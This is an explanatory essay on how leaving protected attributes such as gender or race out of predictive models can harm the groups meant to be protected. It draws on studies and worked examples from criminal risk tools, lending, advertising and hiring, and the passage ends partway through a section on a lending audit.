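# When withholding information or concepts from a model harms those it was meant to protect

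## What it means to withhold information from a model

Courts in the United States often give judges a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to commit a new offence before trial. Some of the tools that produce these estimates leave out gender, so a woman and a man with the same record get the same score. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers write in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* that these scores overstate women's risk, and that a tool that took gender into account would probably lead to fewer women in detention.

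Withholding information from a model means deliberately keeping a fact, an attribute such as gender, a concept or a body of text out of its input, its internal workings or its training. A model here is a program that has learned patterns from data and turns an input (a court file, a question typed into a chatbot) into an output (a risk score, an answer). People usually withhold information to protect someone. Race, gender, age and religion are protected attributes, meaning that law or ethics restricts unequal treatment based on them. Deleting race from the file seems to be the simplest way to keep it out of a decision. In some cases, withholding information leaves the people it was meant to protect worse off.

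### Five places to withhold

Developers, companies and regulators can withhold information at five places.

- The input. Designers delete a protected attribute from the data that a model receives about each person. The Alan Turing Institute, in *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, describes this as the most basic fairness measure and gives hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis as typical uses. The result is a blind model. The same predictor with the attribute among its inputs is an aware model.
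- The internal representations. A neural network converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which can encode a person's gender even when no input field states it. Concept erasure edits the activations so that a specified kind of classifier can no longer read the chosen concept from them.
- The training data. Data filtering removes chosen text, such as descriptions of abuse or of dangerous chemistry, before anyone trains the model.
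- The trained weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a finished model's knowledge lies in them. Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model that already has it.
- The records that auditors may see. A company may never collect its customers' race, or may give an outside reviewer nothing but totals. The model's outputs stay as they were, but outsiders lose the means of finding out whom those outputs hurt.

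### Scores, thresholds and proxies

Much of the evidence on withholding concerns models that output a probability, such as a 30 percent chance of a new arrest. These scores are calibrated if predicted and actual rates agree, meaning that about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk are arrested again. A score that is blind to sex can be calibrated for a whole population but too high for the women in it and too low for the men.

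A score affects people only when somebody acts on it, and institutions usually act when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a court detains every defendant who scores 30 percent or more. A woman whose actual risk is 25 percent goes to jail if withholding an attribute from the model raises her score to 32 percent. Another woman, whose score rises from an accurate 5 percent to 12 percent, goes home either way. The error is seven points in both cases, so measuring how far withholding distorts scores is not enough to measure harm. The right threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. If a warranted intervention does three units of good and a needless one does one unit of harm, intervening does at least as much good as harm on average when the probability that it is warranted is 25 percent or higher, because 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1.

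A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a withheld attribute. Postal code, schooling and previous employment can all carry information about race. The Alan Turing Institute considers it practically impossible to identify every proxy in a large dataset, and several inputs that are each only weakly related to an attribute can together form a strong proxy. Deleting an attribute often fails to remove discrimination because its proxies remain. A blind model also sometimes loses very little accuracy, because the proxies still carry most of the deleted information.

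### Backfire and mere failure

Withholding information from a model backfires when it leaves the people it was meant to protect worse off than they would have been if the same system had been given the information. For example, a risk tool that ignores gender may serve women better than an unaided judge would, but withholding gender still backfires if the same tool would have served women even better with it.

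The people a developer wants to protect by withholding information from a model may be those the model is used to assess, such as defendants, patients or loan applicants. They may also be the model's users, or third parties who never use it. A chatbot with no information about a certain poison may protect a poisoner's intended victim but fail a parent whose child has just swallowed it. Whether that counts as a backfire depends on whom the developer meant to protect, so no one can show that a developer has failed if it never said whom.

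Some people would reject this way of counting because they object to the use of race or gender on principle, whatever the results. Nyarko and colleagues tested how firm this objection is among the general public, computer scientists and lawyers. Most respondents at first preferred blind pretrial tools, but support for using race and gender rose substantially among those who read a short passage on the possibility that blinding raises detention rates for Black and female defendants. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 100 online workers, in which 21 percent thought it fair to include race, and 42 percent thought so if race made the prediction more accurate. So a good many people value blindness as a means to better outcomes and would count a backfire against it, though those who hold it as a principle may accept a backfire.

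Withholding information can also fail to help. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser (the source audience) and found other users who resembled them. After the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued over housing discrimination, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to build a modified version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job ads. Its algorithm did not use zip code, school, age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, or the profile field for whom a user was interested in. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, drew source audiences of known make-up from the voter records of New York and North Carolina, ran them through both tools, and compared the results.

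The modified tool still produced skewed audiences, similar to those of the ordinary tool. When the source audience was all women, 96.1 percent of the ad's deliveries went to women with the ordinary tool and 91.2 percent with the modified one. The age patterns were almost the same. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers estimated what share of a large list of Black voters in North Carolina, and of a similar list of white voters, each audience contained. When the source audience was Black voters, the ordinary tool's audience included 61.0 percent of the Black list and 16.0 percent of the white one, compared with 62.3 and 12.3 percent for the modified tool. Over 20 repeated draws, the modified tool's racial skew was slightly smaller than the ordinary tool's. The racial figures cover only people on the voter lists, a small part of each audience, and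 the researchers call them suggestive. The researchers also tested a job ad, acting as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff and using Facebook employees as the source. The modified tool delivered the ad to an audience that was 88 percent male, compared with 54 percent for a random source.

On the measures in the study, women and Black users were about as well off as before, perhaps slightly better, so none of this is a backfire. The new tool could still have harmed them indirectly, if employers trusted it and stopped checking who saw their ads. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that such trust would be misplaced, but they did not measure how many advertisers trusted the tool.

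The remedy that followed relied on measuring the attributes. Under a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta (formerly Facebook) stopped using the modified tool for housing ads. It built a system that compares the people who see an ad with the people eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race, and adjusts bids to narrow the gap. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same ads with and without the system and found that it reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person. They also report that the official reviewer receives counts for each ad, broken down by group and with noise added for privacy, but no cost data. The reviewer can repeat Meta's calculations but has little means of checking the counts used in them.

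### Why information should help

A result in decision theory gives a general reason to expect harm from withholding information. Blackwell (1951) showed in *Comparison of Experiments* that if one source's signals can be produced by scrambling or blurring another's, every decision-maker does at least as well with the original source, whatever the goal. A dataset without its gender column is a degraded copy of the full dataset, so the result applies to it directly. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of the same point for a single decision-maker. Free information never lowers expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities), as long as the decision-maker uses the information correctly and for the right goal.

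*The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) illustrates the proof with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Rain falls on 20 percent of days. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 in the rain and −1 on a dry day, and leaving it at home is worth 0. When the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95 percent; otherwise it is 15 percent. These figures imply that the barometer falls on one day in sixteen.

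| Barometer | Share of days | Chance of rain | Value of taking the umbrella | Value of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not consulted | all | 20% | −0.2 | 0 |
| Fallen | 1/16 | 95% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Not fallen | 15/16 | 15% | −0.4 | 0 |

Without the barometer, the best policy is to leave the umbrella at home, which gains an average of 0. With the barometer, the best policy is to take the umbrella on days when the barometer has fallen, which gains an average of 1/16 × 2.8, or 0.175 a day.

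The first step of Good's proof is that a fixed policy has the same average value whether or not one looks at the barometer. For example, always carrying the umbrella still yields 1/16 × 2.8 − 15/16 × 0.4 = −0.2. The second step is that a person who looks can follow the best fixed policy on most days and depart from it when something else is better, which can only raise the average.

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, apply the theorem to a doctor choosing between two treatments. The gain from an extra fact equals the share of patients whose best treatment changes once the doctor learns it, multiplied by the average benefit of the change to those patients. Withholding the fact loses exactly that gain, which is zero if the fact would change nobody's treatment.

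Withholding information can also leave predictions just as accurate when better information is available. Schurz imagines a woodworking factory hiring for a job that takes physical strength. Men are stronger on average, so sex predicts performance, but once the factory has tested each applicant's strength, sex adds nothing to the prediction and hiding it harms nobody. Without the test, an employer who goes by sex will hire stronger workers on average but will also turn away some very strong women. Good's theorem concerns only the average result, so it doesn't rule out this harm to individuals. Schurz considers their treatment unfair and recommends measuring strength. Choosing at random, which many people regard as fair, would in most cases pass over the more capable candidate even more often than choosing by sex.

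### What must fail for withholding to help

The theorem has conditions, and philosophers dispute how widely it applies. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its general conclusion false. Schurz answers that the counterexamples involve costly information, or puzzles in which an earlier event has settled or predicted the choice. With real models the conditions fail in more ordinary ways, and withholding information can help only if at least one of them fails.

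Good's theorem concerns the decision-maker's utility, so more information can still harm other people if the decision-maker has the wrong goal. An advertising platform designed to maximize clicks will predict them better if it has users' gender, and it may then show a job ad mostly to men. When a model has dangerous knowledge, the relevant decision-maker is the user, and accurate instructions would help a user who wants to poison someone.

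The labels may be biased. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it often stands in for something nobody can observe. Criminal risk tools, for instance, learn from arrests when the concern is offending. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record under heavy policing, but is more likely to be arrested again. If where people live has little effect on offending itself, a model that learns from arrests and includes neighbourhood gives the higher score to the person with the lower risk of offending.

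They prove that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the feature correlates with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The proof assumes that the estimate is linear in that feature. If the record differs from the truth only by independent random error, more information helps, as Good argued. In practice, the data usually don't include the true outcome, so whether the condition holds is partly a matter of assumption.

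Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check this more directly with health data, which contained both spending and illness. They trained two models to predict patients' future medical costs, one with 150 inputs and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. The smaller model lacked past spending as well as race, sex and age, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing race.

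The decision-maker may misuse the information. A recruiter who exaggerates the link between sex and ability can make worse decisions when told applicants' sex, and Schurz agrees that such a recruiter should leave it out. Manski and colleagues assume that clinicians have accurate probabilities, but they acknowledge research suggesting that doctors judge pain and cardiac risk less reliably in Black patients. They propose better training and decision tools, which they expect to work better than discarding the information. That is persuasive if someone will provide the training, but otherwise withholding the information may be the best option left.

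People may change their behavior because of what a model will receive. Good's decision-maker observes a world that doesn't react to being observed, just as the weather doesn't change when somebody reads a barometer. But a patient who expects an insurer to see a genetic test may refuse the test. If a rule keeps the result from the insurer, the patient may take it, which can leave the patient healthier and the doctor better informed.

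Finally, a person may have an interest in not being known. Privacy law protects this interest, but a calculation of decision quality leaves it out. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency whose Google ads for small-business support were going disproportionately to men. Correcting the skew required using Google's guesses about users' gender. Corpus and Koenecke regard such guesses as a harm in themselves, since users have little control over how the platform classifies them. Google labels users "unknown" when it has no guess. These users may more often be poor or non-binary, and an advertiser who balances a campaign by targeting only users labelled male or female excludes them.

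## How removing a protected attribute distorts a prediction

If a model that is blind to gender fits its data well, its score for a record is the average outcome among everybody with that record. The score therefore lies somewhere between the men's rate and the women's. Write x for the permitted inputs (here, the record), a for the group, r(x,a) for the aware score and r(x) for the blind one. Then

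r(x) = Σₐ P(a|x) · r(x,a)

where P(a|x) is the share of people with record x who belong to group a. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, derive the formula for insurance, where the score is an expected claim. It holds for any outcome, because the number of reoffenders with a given record is just the number of men plus the number of women.

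### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same criminal record. Of these, 800 are men, 50 percent of whom will reoffend if released, and 200 are women, 30 percent of whom will. An aware model, which uses sex as an input, predicts a 50 percent risk for the men and 30 percent for the women. A blind model, which doesn't, predicts the pooled rate for everyone, 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46 percent. This prediction is calibrated for the group as a whole, since 460 of the 1,000 will reoffend, but it is 16 percentage points too high for the women and 4 too low for the men.

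A court that detains everyone who scores 40 percent or more will hold the 800 men whichever model it uses. It will release the 200 women if it uses the aware model, but hold them all if it uses the blind model, including 140 who would not have reoffended.

Detaining the 200 women fails even the court's own standard. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that detention is worthwhile when a defendant's risk exceeds the cost of detaining one person divided by the value of preventing one crime. A threshold of 40 percent therefore implies that preventing one crime is worth 2.5 detentions. Detaining the 200 women prevents 60 crimes, which is enough to justify only 150 detentions.

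When two groups share a record, each group's error is the gap between their rates multiplied by the other group's share of the people with that record. The women's error is 20 × 0.8 = 16 points and the men's is 20 × 0.2 = 4. The smaller group therefore has the larger error. If 990 men and 10 women shared the record, the blind score would be 49.8 percent, and the women would be treated almost exactly like men.

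With a threshold below 30 percent or above 50, the two models lead to the same decisions. At a threshold of 48 percent, the court would hold the men if it used the aware model, but with the blind model it would release everyone, including 400 men who go on to reoffend. Blinding the model at this threshold helps the men but harms the victims of those who reoffend.

The blind and aware scores are the same in two situations. The first is when the attribute adds nothing to the prediction once the record is known, as in Schurz's factory that tests its applicants' strength. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) constructs an insurance example of the same kind. The second is when the group can be determined exactly from the record, so P(a|x) is always 0 or 1 and deleting the attribute removes no information.

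### Whom blinding hurts

The direction of the effect depends on whether the group's true rate is above or below the pooled rate for people with the same record, and on whether a high score brings a burden, such as detention, or a benefit, such as a job.

| | Group's true rate is below the pooled rate, so the blind score is too high | Group's true rate is above the pooled rate, so the blind score is too low |
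|---|---|---|
| **A high score brings a burden** | Blinding hurts the group (women facing detention) | Blinding favours the group (men facing detention) |
| **A high score brings a benefit** | Blinding favours the group (applicants whose score overstates their chance of success) | Blinding hurts the group (patients whose score understates their need for a test) |

The comparison has to be between people with the same record, because overall rates can be misleading. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan simulated a company that hires from a pool in which about two thirds of the applicants are men. The women had less experience on average, for social reasons, but many were as suitable as men with more. A model trained on experience and gender chose a group that was 27 percent female. Since women made up about a third of the applicants, a manager might well have suspected the gender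 column and deleted it. When Reid and O'Callaghan deleted it, women's share fell to 17 percent, and accuracy fell from 77 to 74 percent. The model trained with gender had lowered men's scores to allow for their greater experience. Women were the stronger candidates at any given level of experience, which puts them in the bottom right cell of the table.

The table shows the direction of the harm but not its size. For each person whose decision changes, the expected loss is proportional to the distance between that person's true risk and the threshold. When a blind score pushes a woman whose true risk is 39 percent over a threshold of 40 percent, the court counts her loss as small because it was nearly indifferent between the two decisions, though she may value the loss differently. A large gain in accuracy can therefore improve outcomes only slightly. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity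 in Diabetes Screening* reports that including race and ethnicity made risk models substantially more accurate, but that the gains in clinical utility were "surprisingly modest".

### Inputs that mean different things in different groups

In the detention example, a model given gender as an input could correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every woman's score. A fixed correction isn't enough when an input predicts the outcome strongly in one group and weakly in another. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of subgroup validity, a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres.

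Prior arrests may be such an input. Nyarko and colleagues cite the argument that uneven policing can make the arrest records of Black defendants relatively uninformative about future offending, so a race-blind tool may overstate their risk. They suggest that speeding tickets could similarly inflate the insurance premiums of Black and Hispanic drivers, if police ticket them more readily for the same driving.

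Suppose that people with no prior arrests have a 10 percent risk in both a lightly policed group and a heavily policed one. Each arrest adds 6 percentage points to the risk in the lightly policed group and 2 in the heavily policed group. If the groups have the same number of people at each arrest count, a model blind to group will add 4 points per arrest for everybody. Its scores are right for people with no arrests, but it gives a person with five arrests a score of 30 percent, when the true risk is 40 percent in the lightly policed group and 20 percent in the heavily policed one. The model does the most harm to people in the heavily policed group who have the longest records.

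Adding a race column to a simple model would not fix this, because the column moves every score in a group by the same amount and leaves the weight given to an arrest unchanged. The model has to weigh arrests separately in each group, which in practice means fitting a model to each group or adding terms that combine race with arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend group-specific models where the recorded outcome is accurate. If the outcome is itself a new arrest, these models will learn the uneven policing too.

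### Permitted inputs that absorb the missing attribute

Deleting an attribute changes how a model uses the remaining inputs. If gender predicts reoffending but the model can't use it, anything correlated with gender becomes useful for prediction, even if it has no bearing on crime.

Suppose the file on the 1,000 defendants also records hair length. Nine in ten of the women and one in ten of the men have long hair, and hair length has no connection with reoffending once gender is known. A model that is blind to gender but uses hair length will produce two scores, one for defendants with long hair and one for those with short hair.

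| | Women | Men | Reoffend | Blind score | Decision at 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 180 | 80 | 94 | 36% | Release |
| Short hair | 20 | 720 | 366 | 49% | Detain |

Using hair length as a proxy keeps 180 of the 200 women out of jail. The 20 with short hair are worse off than when the file didn't include hair length, since their score rises from 46 percent to 49. The proxy also frees 80 long-haired men who would have been held. Proxies can thus protect most of a group while concentrating the error on its atypical members. Deleting the proxies along with the attribute, a common next step, can therefore hurt the group as a whole, and in this example all 200 women would be jailed.

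Some developers use the protected attribute during training to push the model towards equal selection rates for each group, but withhold it when the model makes predictions. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) studied how this affects atypical members of a group. Such a model can raise women's selection rate only by rewarding features that women tend to have.

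In their simplest test, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair. Simply deleting gender would have done no harm, because it didn't help predict hiring once experience was known. But when the researchers applied a published method for equalising selection rates without gender as an input, it came close to equality by favouring long hair. Several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have got under the old practice, and several long-haired men with too little experience were hired.

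The researchers found a milder version of this effect in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at an American university. The real admission rates for men and women were within a percentage point of each other, so the researchers added artificial bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features were only weakly correlated with gender. When the researchers applied the equalising method to the half of the records they had kept for testing, 43 students lost their places. Five of them were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. A measure meant to help women left these five worse off, though the number is small and the bias was artificial.

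Lipton and colleagues also compare this approach with openly using a different threshold for each group. They prove that, for any pair of selection rates, the best rule with separate thresholds is at least as accurate as any blind rule. The most accurate way to select 20 percent of women, for example, is to choose those most likely to succeed, and a blind rule that sorts them partly by hair will pick some of the wrong ones. On a census dataset for predicting high incomes, the blind method selected women at 29 percent of the rate for men. Separate thresholds raised this to 53 percent with the same accuracy.

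### Training with the attribute and averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor offer a compromise for cases in which the law or public opinion rules out different scores for different groups. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, were concerned with models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a service, and they tested their method on data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers. The designer trains the model with the protected attribute, so that the other inputs have no reason to stand in for it. At prediction, the designer replaces each person's own attribute with the same average for everybody. Lindholm and colleagues, who name Pope and Sydnor as a forerunner, write the general form as

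r*(x) = Σₐ P*(a) · r(x,a)

The compromise differs from the blind score only in how it weights the aware scores. A blind model weights them by P(a|x), which is in effect a guess at the person's group based on the record. The compromise uses fixed weights P*(a), usually each group's share of the whole population, so the record no longer serves as a clue to group membership.

With weights of 80 and 20 percent, all 1,000 defendants score 46 percent, whatever the length of their hair. Short-haired women no longer get a worse score than other women. But the court now detains all 200 women, including the 180 who would have avoided detention if the model had used hair length as a proxy. Averaging out removes the influence of proxies and still moves scores towards a common value, so it does not help a group that needs its own score.

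The method does better against the alternative Pope and Sydnor had in mind, a ban on every contentious input, such as zip code or credit score. These inputs often carry legitimate information as well as information about race. Averaging out keeps whatever they predict within each group, so it retains accuracy that a ban would lose. In the *Iowa Law Review*, Prince and Schwarcz list a requirement of this kind among possible legal responses to proxy discrimination. Firms would have to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

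Training the model still requires collecting the attribute. Insurers often can't collect ethnicity, so Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that needs the attribute for only some customers. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network with complete records, and much more accurate than one trained only on the customers whose attributes were known. The fixed weights are also open to dispute. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a different adjustment, which in its example raises the premium for the riskiest policyholders above even the aware price for men, the costlier group.

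### The case that blindness need not cost accuracy

Many researchers infer from results like these that designers should keep protected attributes. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026), for instance, recommends at least an initial round of training on every potentially relevant variable, so that the model doesn't miss patterns in minority groups. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) disputes the assumption that leaving out a protected attribute must make predictions worse.

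Höltgen and Oliver start from model multiplicity, which means that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data. Suppose a tenth of the population has a 55 percent chance of the outcome. Predicting "yes" for these people is right 55 percent of the time and predicting "no" is right 45 percent of the time, so a model that switched from "yes" to "no" for all of them would lose only one point of overall accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver prove a general bound along these lines. When many people are close to the threshold, two models with nearly the same accuracy can select very different people, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them. American discrimination law has a related idea, the less discriminatory alternative. A practice that disadvantages a group is hard to justify if another would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

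They also argue that an aware model can exaggerate a difference between groups. Logistic regression, a very common method, adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Group membership shifts the total by a fixed amount. The curve is steepest in the middle, so a shift that raises a probability from 90 to 95 percent would raise one at the usual threshold of 50 percent to 68 percent.

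A small test used education and sex to predict whether people in New York census data earned at least $50,000. The model that used sex predicted this income for men with at least an associate's degree and women with at least a master's. Near the threshold, it overestimated men's chances of earning that much and underestimated women's.

| Model | Accuracy | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|
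| Logistic regression with sex | 70.0% | 47.7% | 21.2% |
| Logistic regression without sex | 69.9% | 38.9% | 44.9% |
| Boosted trees with sex | 70.3% | 38.9% | 21.2% |

The last row shows a more flexible model, which can fit each sex separately. It selects fewer men than the aware logistic regression but no more women. So the rigidity of logistic regression explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest comes from the data, in which women earned less than men with the same education.

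In their main experiments, Höltgen and Oliver compared models that had access to a protected attribute, such as sex, race or citizenship, with models that did not. They used two large US census datasets and the records of 69,372 Swiss job seekers. Removing the attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1 percent, and sometimes raised it. The gap in selection rates between groups shrank by 15 to 80 percent.

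An Austrian plan for rationing job training used a model to sort job seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment, and reserved the expensive training for those at medium risk. The model lowered women's estimated chances of finding work, and lowered them further for women with care obligations, which it didn't count against men. About 5 percent of women and 3 percent of men fell into the high-risk class, which made them ineligible. Defenders said the model reflected people's real chances on the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver approximated it with the Swiss data. When their more flexible model had gender as an input, it put 8.3 percent of women and 3.9 percent of men in the high-risk class. Without gender, the figures were 6.1 and 4.5 percent, and the model ranked people by risk about equally well. They conclude that "real chances" can't justify the disparity, because its size depends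 on modelling choices that the data don't determine.

This is good evidence against the claims that blindness must noticeably reduce accuracy or that it harms every group. It is compatible with Good's theorem, which assumes that the decision-maker uses the extra information correctly. A logistic regression with a single adjustment for sex may not. It also agrees with the two-by-two table, which predicts that blinding will favour women when a high score brings a benefit and their rate is below the pooled rate, as in the New York data, and when a high risk score brings a burden and their rate is above it, as in the job-training case.

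Höltgen and Oliver measure fairness by the gap in selection rates, a measure that does not address the complaint of the 200 women in the detention example. With the aware model, the court detains all of the men and none of the women, a gap of 100 percentage points. With the blind model, it detains everyone, so the gap is zero. By this measure the blind model is perfectly fair, even though the court jails 140 women who would not have reoffended.

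Overall accuracy would hardly change either. The aware model decides correctly for 540 of the 1,000 defendants and the blind model for 460. If these 1,000 were part of a caseload of 20,000 and the other decisions stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points, well within the range that Höltgen and Oliver treat as negligible.

They advise building models with and without protected attributes and comparing them, rather than leaving the attributes out by default, and they note that the benefits of including them may outweigh the harms in some health settings. They did not test blindness against separate thresholds for each group, which Lipton and colleagues prove are at least as accurate for the same selection rates. That proof assumes exact knowledge of each person's probability. Separate thresholds are also legally contested, so a designer who wants to narrow a gap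 may not be able to use them.

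## Credit and criminal justice without race or gender

When someone begins federal probation or supervised release in the United States, a probation officer fills in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). The tool estimates the risk of a new arrest by adding up points for criminal history, employment, substance abuse and other factors, but not gender. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a study by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) that compared the scores of 14,310 offenders with their later arrests.

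The PCRA predicted arrests strongly for both sexes, but the same score meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man. Among people with 10 to 12 points, whom the tool classes as "moderate" risk, women had a 37 percent chance of reoffending and men 52 percent. Overall, men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested again for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested again for a violent crime.

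Each extra point raised the risk by a similar amount for women and men, so a fixed correction for women would remove most of the error. Skeem and colleagues suggest applying it after the tool produces its score. Officers would score everyone the same way but assign a lower probability to a woman's total than to the same total for a man.

The study measured the error in the scores, not how officers acted on it. The federal system uses the PCRA to decide who gets intensive supervision and services, not for sentencing, so a woman with an inflated score risks closer supervision than she needs. That extra supervision may achieve little. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018) reports that low-risk offenders were no more likely to reoffend after officers began to have less contact with them. Skeem and colleagues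 worry more that courts elsewhere will use such gender-neutral tools to decide on punishment.

The PCRA also leaves out race, but this did not produce the same error. In a sample of 34,794 Black and white offenders, a given score corresponded to essentially the same probability of rearrest in both groups. The tool includes age but still overestimated rearrest among people over 40 and underestimated it among those 25 and under. So the effect of leaving out an attribute has to be measured for each tool, and including one doesn't guarantee calibration. All of these comparisons rely on arrests, so uneven policing could hide an error in Black offenders' scores.

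Skeem and colleagues could not say whether tools that include gender avoid the error. Hamilton, Kowalski and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Meters to Yards*, tested this by comparing three ways of building a youth risk tool, the Modified Positive Achievement Change Tool, using the records of 241,596 young people in ten states. One method ignored gender, another tried to give girls and boys equal weight, and the third was specific to each gender. The gender-neutral method was likely to place girls in a higher risk category than their actual reoffending justified. Equal weighting had similar problems, but the gender-specific method removed them.

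Giving the sexes equal weight would not fully correct the blind score in the example of the 1,000 defendants. The score would fall from 46 percent to 40, halfway between the women's true risk and the men's. The error for women would shrink from 16 points to 10, while the error for men would grow from 4 to 10. The true risks of women and men with the same score would still differ by 20 points, as they must under any method that gives both sexes the same score.

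This is stronger evidence of a backfire than the PCRA study, because it compares tools built with and without gender. But it only covers classification, so it doesn't show how many girls received harsher treatment. The evaluation may also be less nationally representative than its subtitle suggests. A related study from the same project, the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Assessing the Construct Validity of the MPACT-6* (2023), used 258,464 records from ten states, with 56.5 percent from a single southern state.

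### Three lending laws in simulation

Lenders face a similar problem, and the law often determines what they may do about it. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulates three legal regimes for non-mortgage consumer loans, using public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international online lender. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, written by one of the researchers, gives examples of each regime and describes what lenders could do under it.

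| What the law allows | Example | How a lender could reduce discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting gender and using it in the model | Singapore | Give the model gender as an input |
| Collecting gender, but not using it as an input to individual decisions | European Union | Rebalance the training data by gender, or use gender when choosing the model's settings |
| Neither | United States | Guess gender with a model trained in a country that allows its collection |

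The researchers trained models under each regime and simulated which applicants a lender would approve. They measured discrimination by comparing positive predictive values for women and men, meaning the percentage of approved applicants in each group who repay their loans. If 95 percent of approved women repay but only 90 percent of approved men do, the lender appears to have held women to a stricter standard.

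By this measure, removing gender from the model increased discrimination by a factor of nearly 2.8. It also reduced the lender's profit by about 0.25 percent, because the lender turned away women who would have repaid. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that in one simulation, letting the model use gender cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50 percent and left men's unchanged.

Traditional statistical models such as logistic regression discriminated because, when men's and women's data were pooled, women's scores mostly reflected the men's data. Machine-learning models discriminated less, and for a different reason. Building one involves choosing which variables to keep and constructing new ones from them. Some variables are useful only in combination with gender, so when the researchers removed gender, this process dropped those variables too.

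Rebalancing the training data undid part of the harm. The lender either removes some men from the data or gives the women more weight, then trains a model that never receives an applicant's gender. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a woman with three years of work experience who is as good a risk as a man with five. In mostly male data, three years of experience looks too risky. After rebalancing, the average risk at three years is closer to the women's, and the lender approves everyone at that level. Creditworthy women get their loans, but so do men who are less likely to repay, which costs the lender money.

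This is consistent with the failure of equal weighting in the ten-state study, even though rebalancing is much the same method. Rebalancing changes the score that women and men share, and more women get loans if the new score meets the lender's threshold, but it can't make the score accurate for both sexes. Whether rebalancing appears to work therefore depends on whether one measures approvals or calibration.

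Imputing gender worked better. The lender trains a second model to guess an applicant's gender from other variables, then uses the guess in place of the applicant's actual gender. The guesses were up to 91 percent accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70 percent and raised profit by 0.15 percent. The method fails the women whom the second model mistakes for men, like the short-haired women in the earlier example. Kelley and colleagues present their fixes as legally permissible, but American lenders would have reason to hesitate, since they exclude proxies for protected attributes as well as the attributes themselves.

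All of these figures come from a simulation, and no lender actually changed its rules. The data also describe people who had already borrowed, so they contain little information about how the applicants lenders usually reject would have repaid. Records from another lender, Mexico's RappiCard, provide some support. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning*, on Paul Gertler's website, describes a study with RappiCard in which splitting the model by gender made the allocation of credit fairer without substantively affecting how well the model predicted repayment.

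### An audit based on profit

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025; revised June 2026) examined 79,251 real three-year personal loans from 2019. A large American online lending platform provided each month's repayments and every variable it used to estimate risk. Software alone approved and priced the loans, without access to race or gender. The platform inferred both from borrowers' names for the audit.

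The researchers wanted to know whether the platform charged some groups more than their risk justified, which the usual tests can't show. Comparing approval or interest rates reveals a gap but not whether differences in creditworthiness explain it. Another common method adjusts for all the variables in the lender's model and looks for a remaining effect of race. If the model doesn't use race, that effect is zero by construction, even if the model's errors disadvantage one group.

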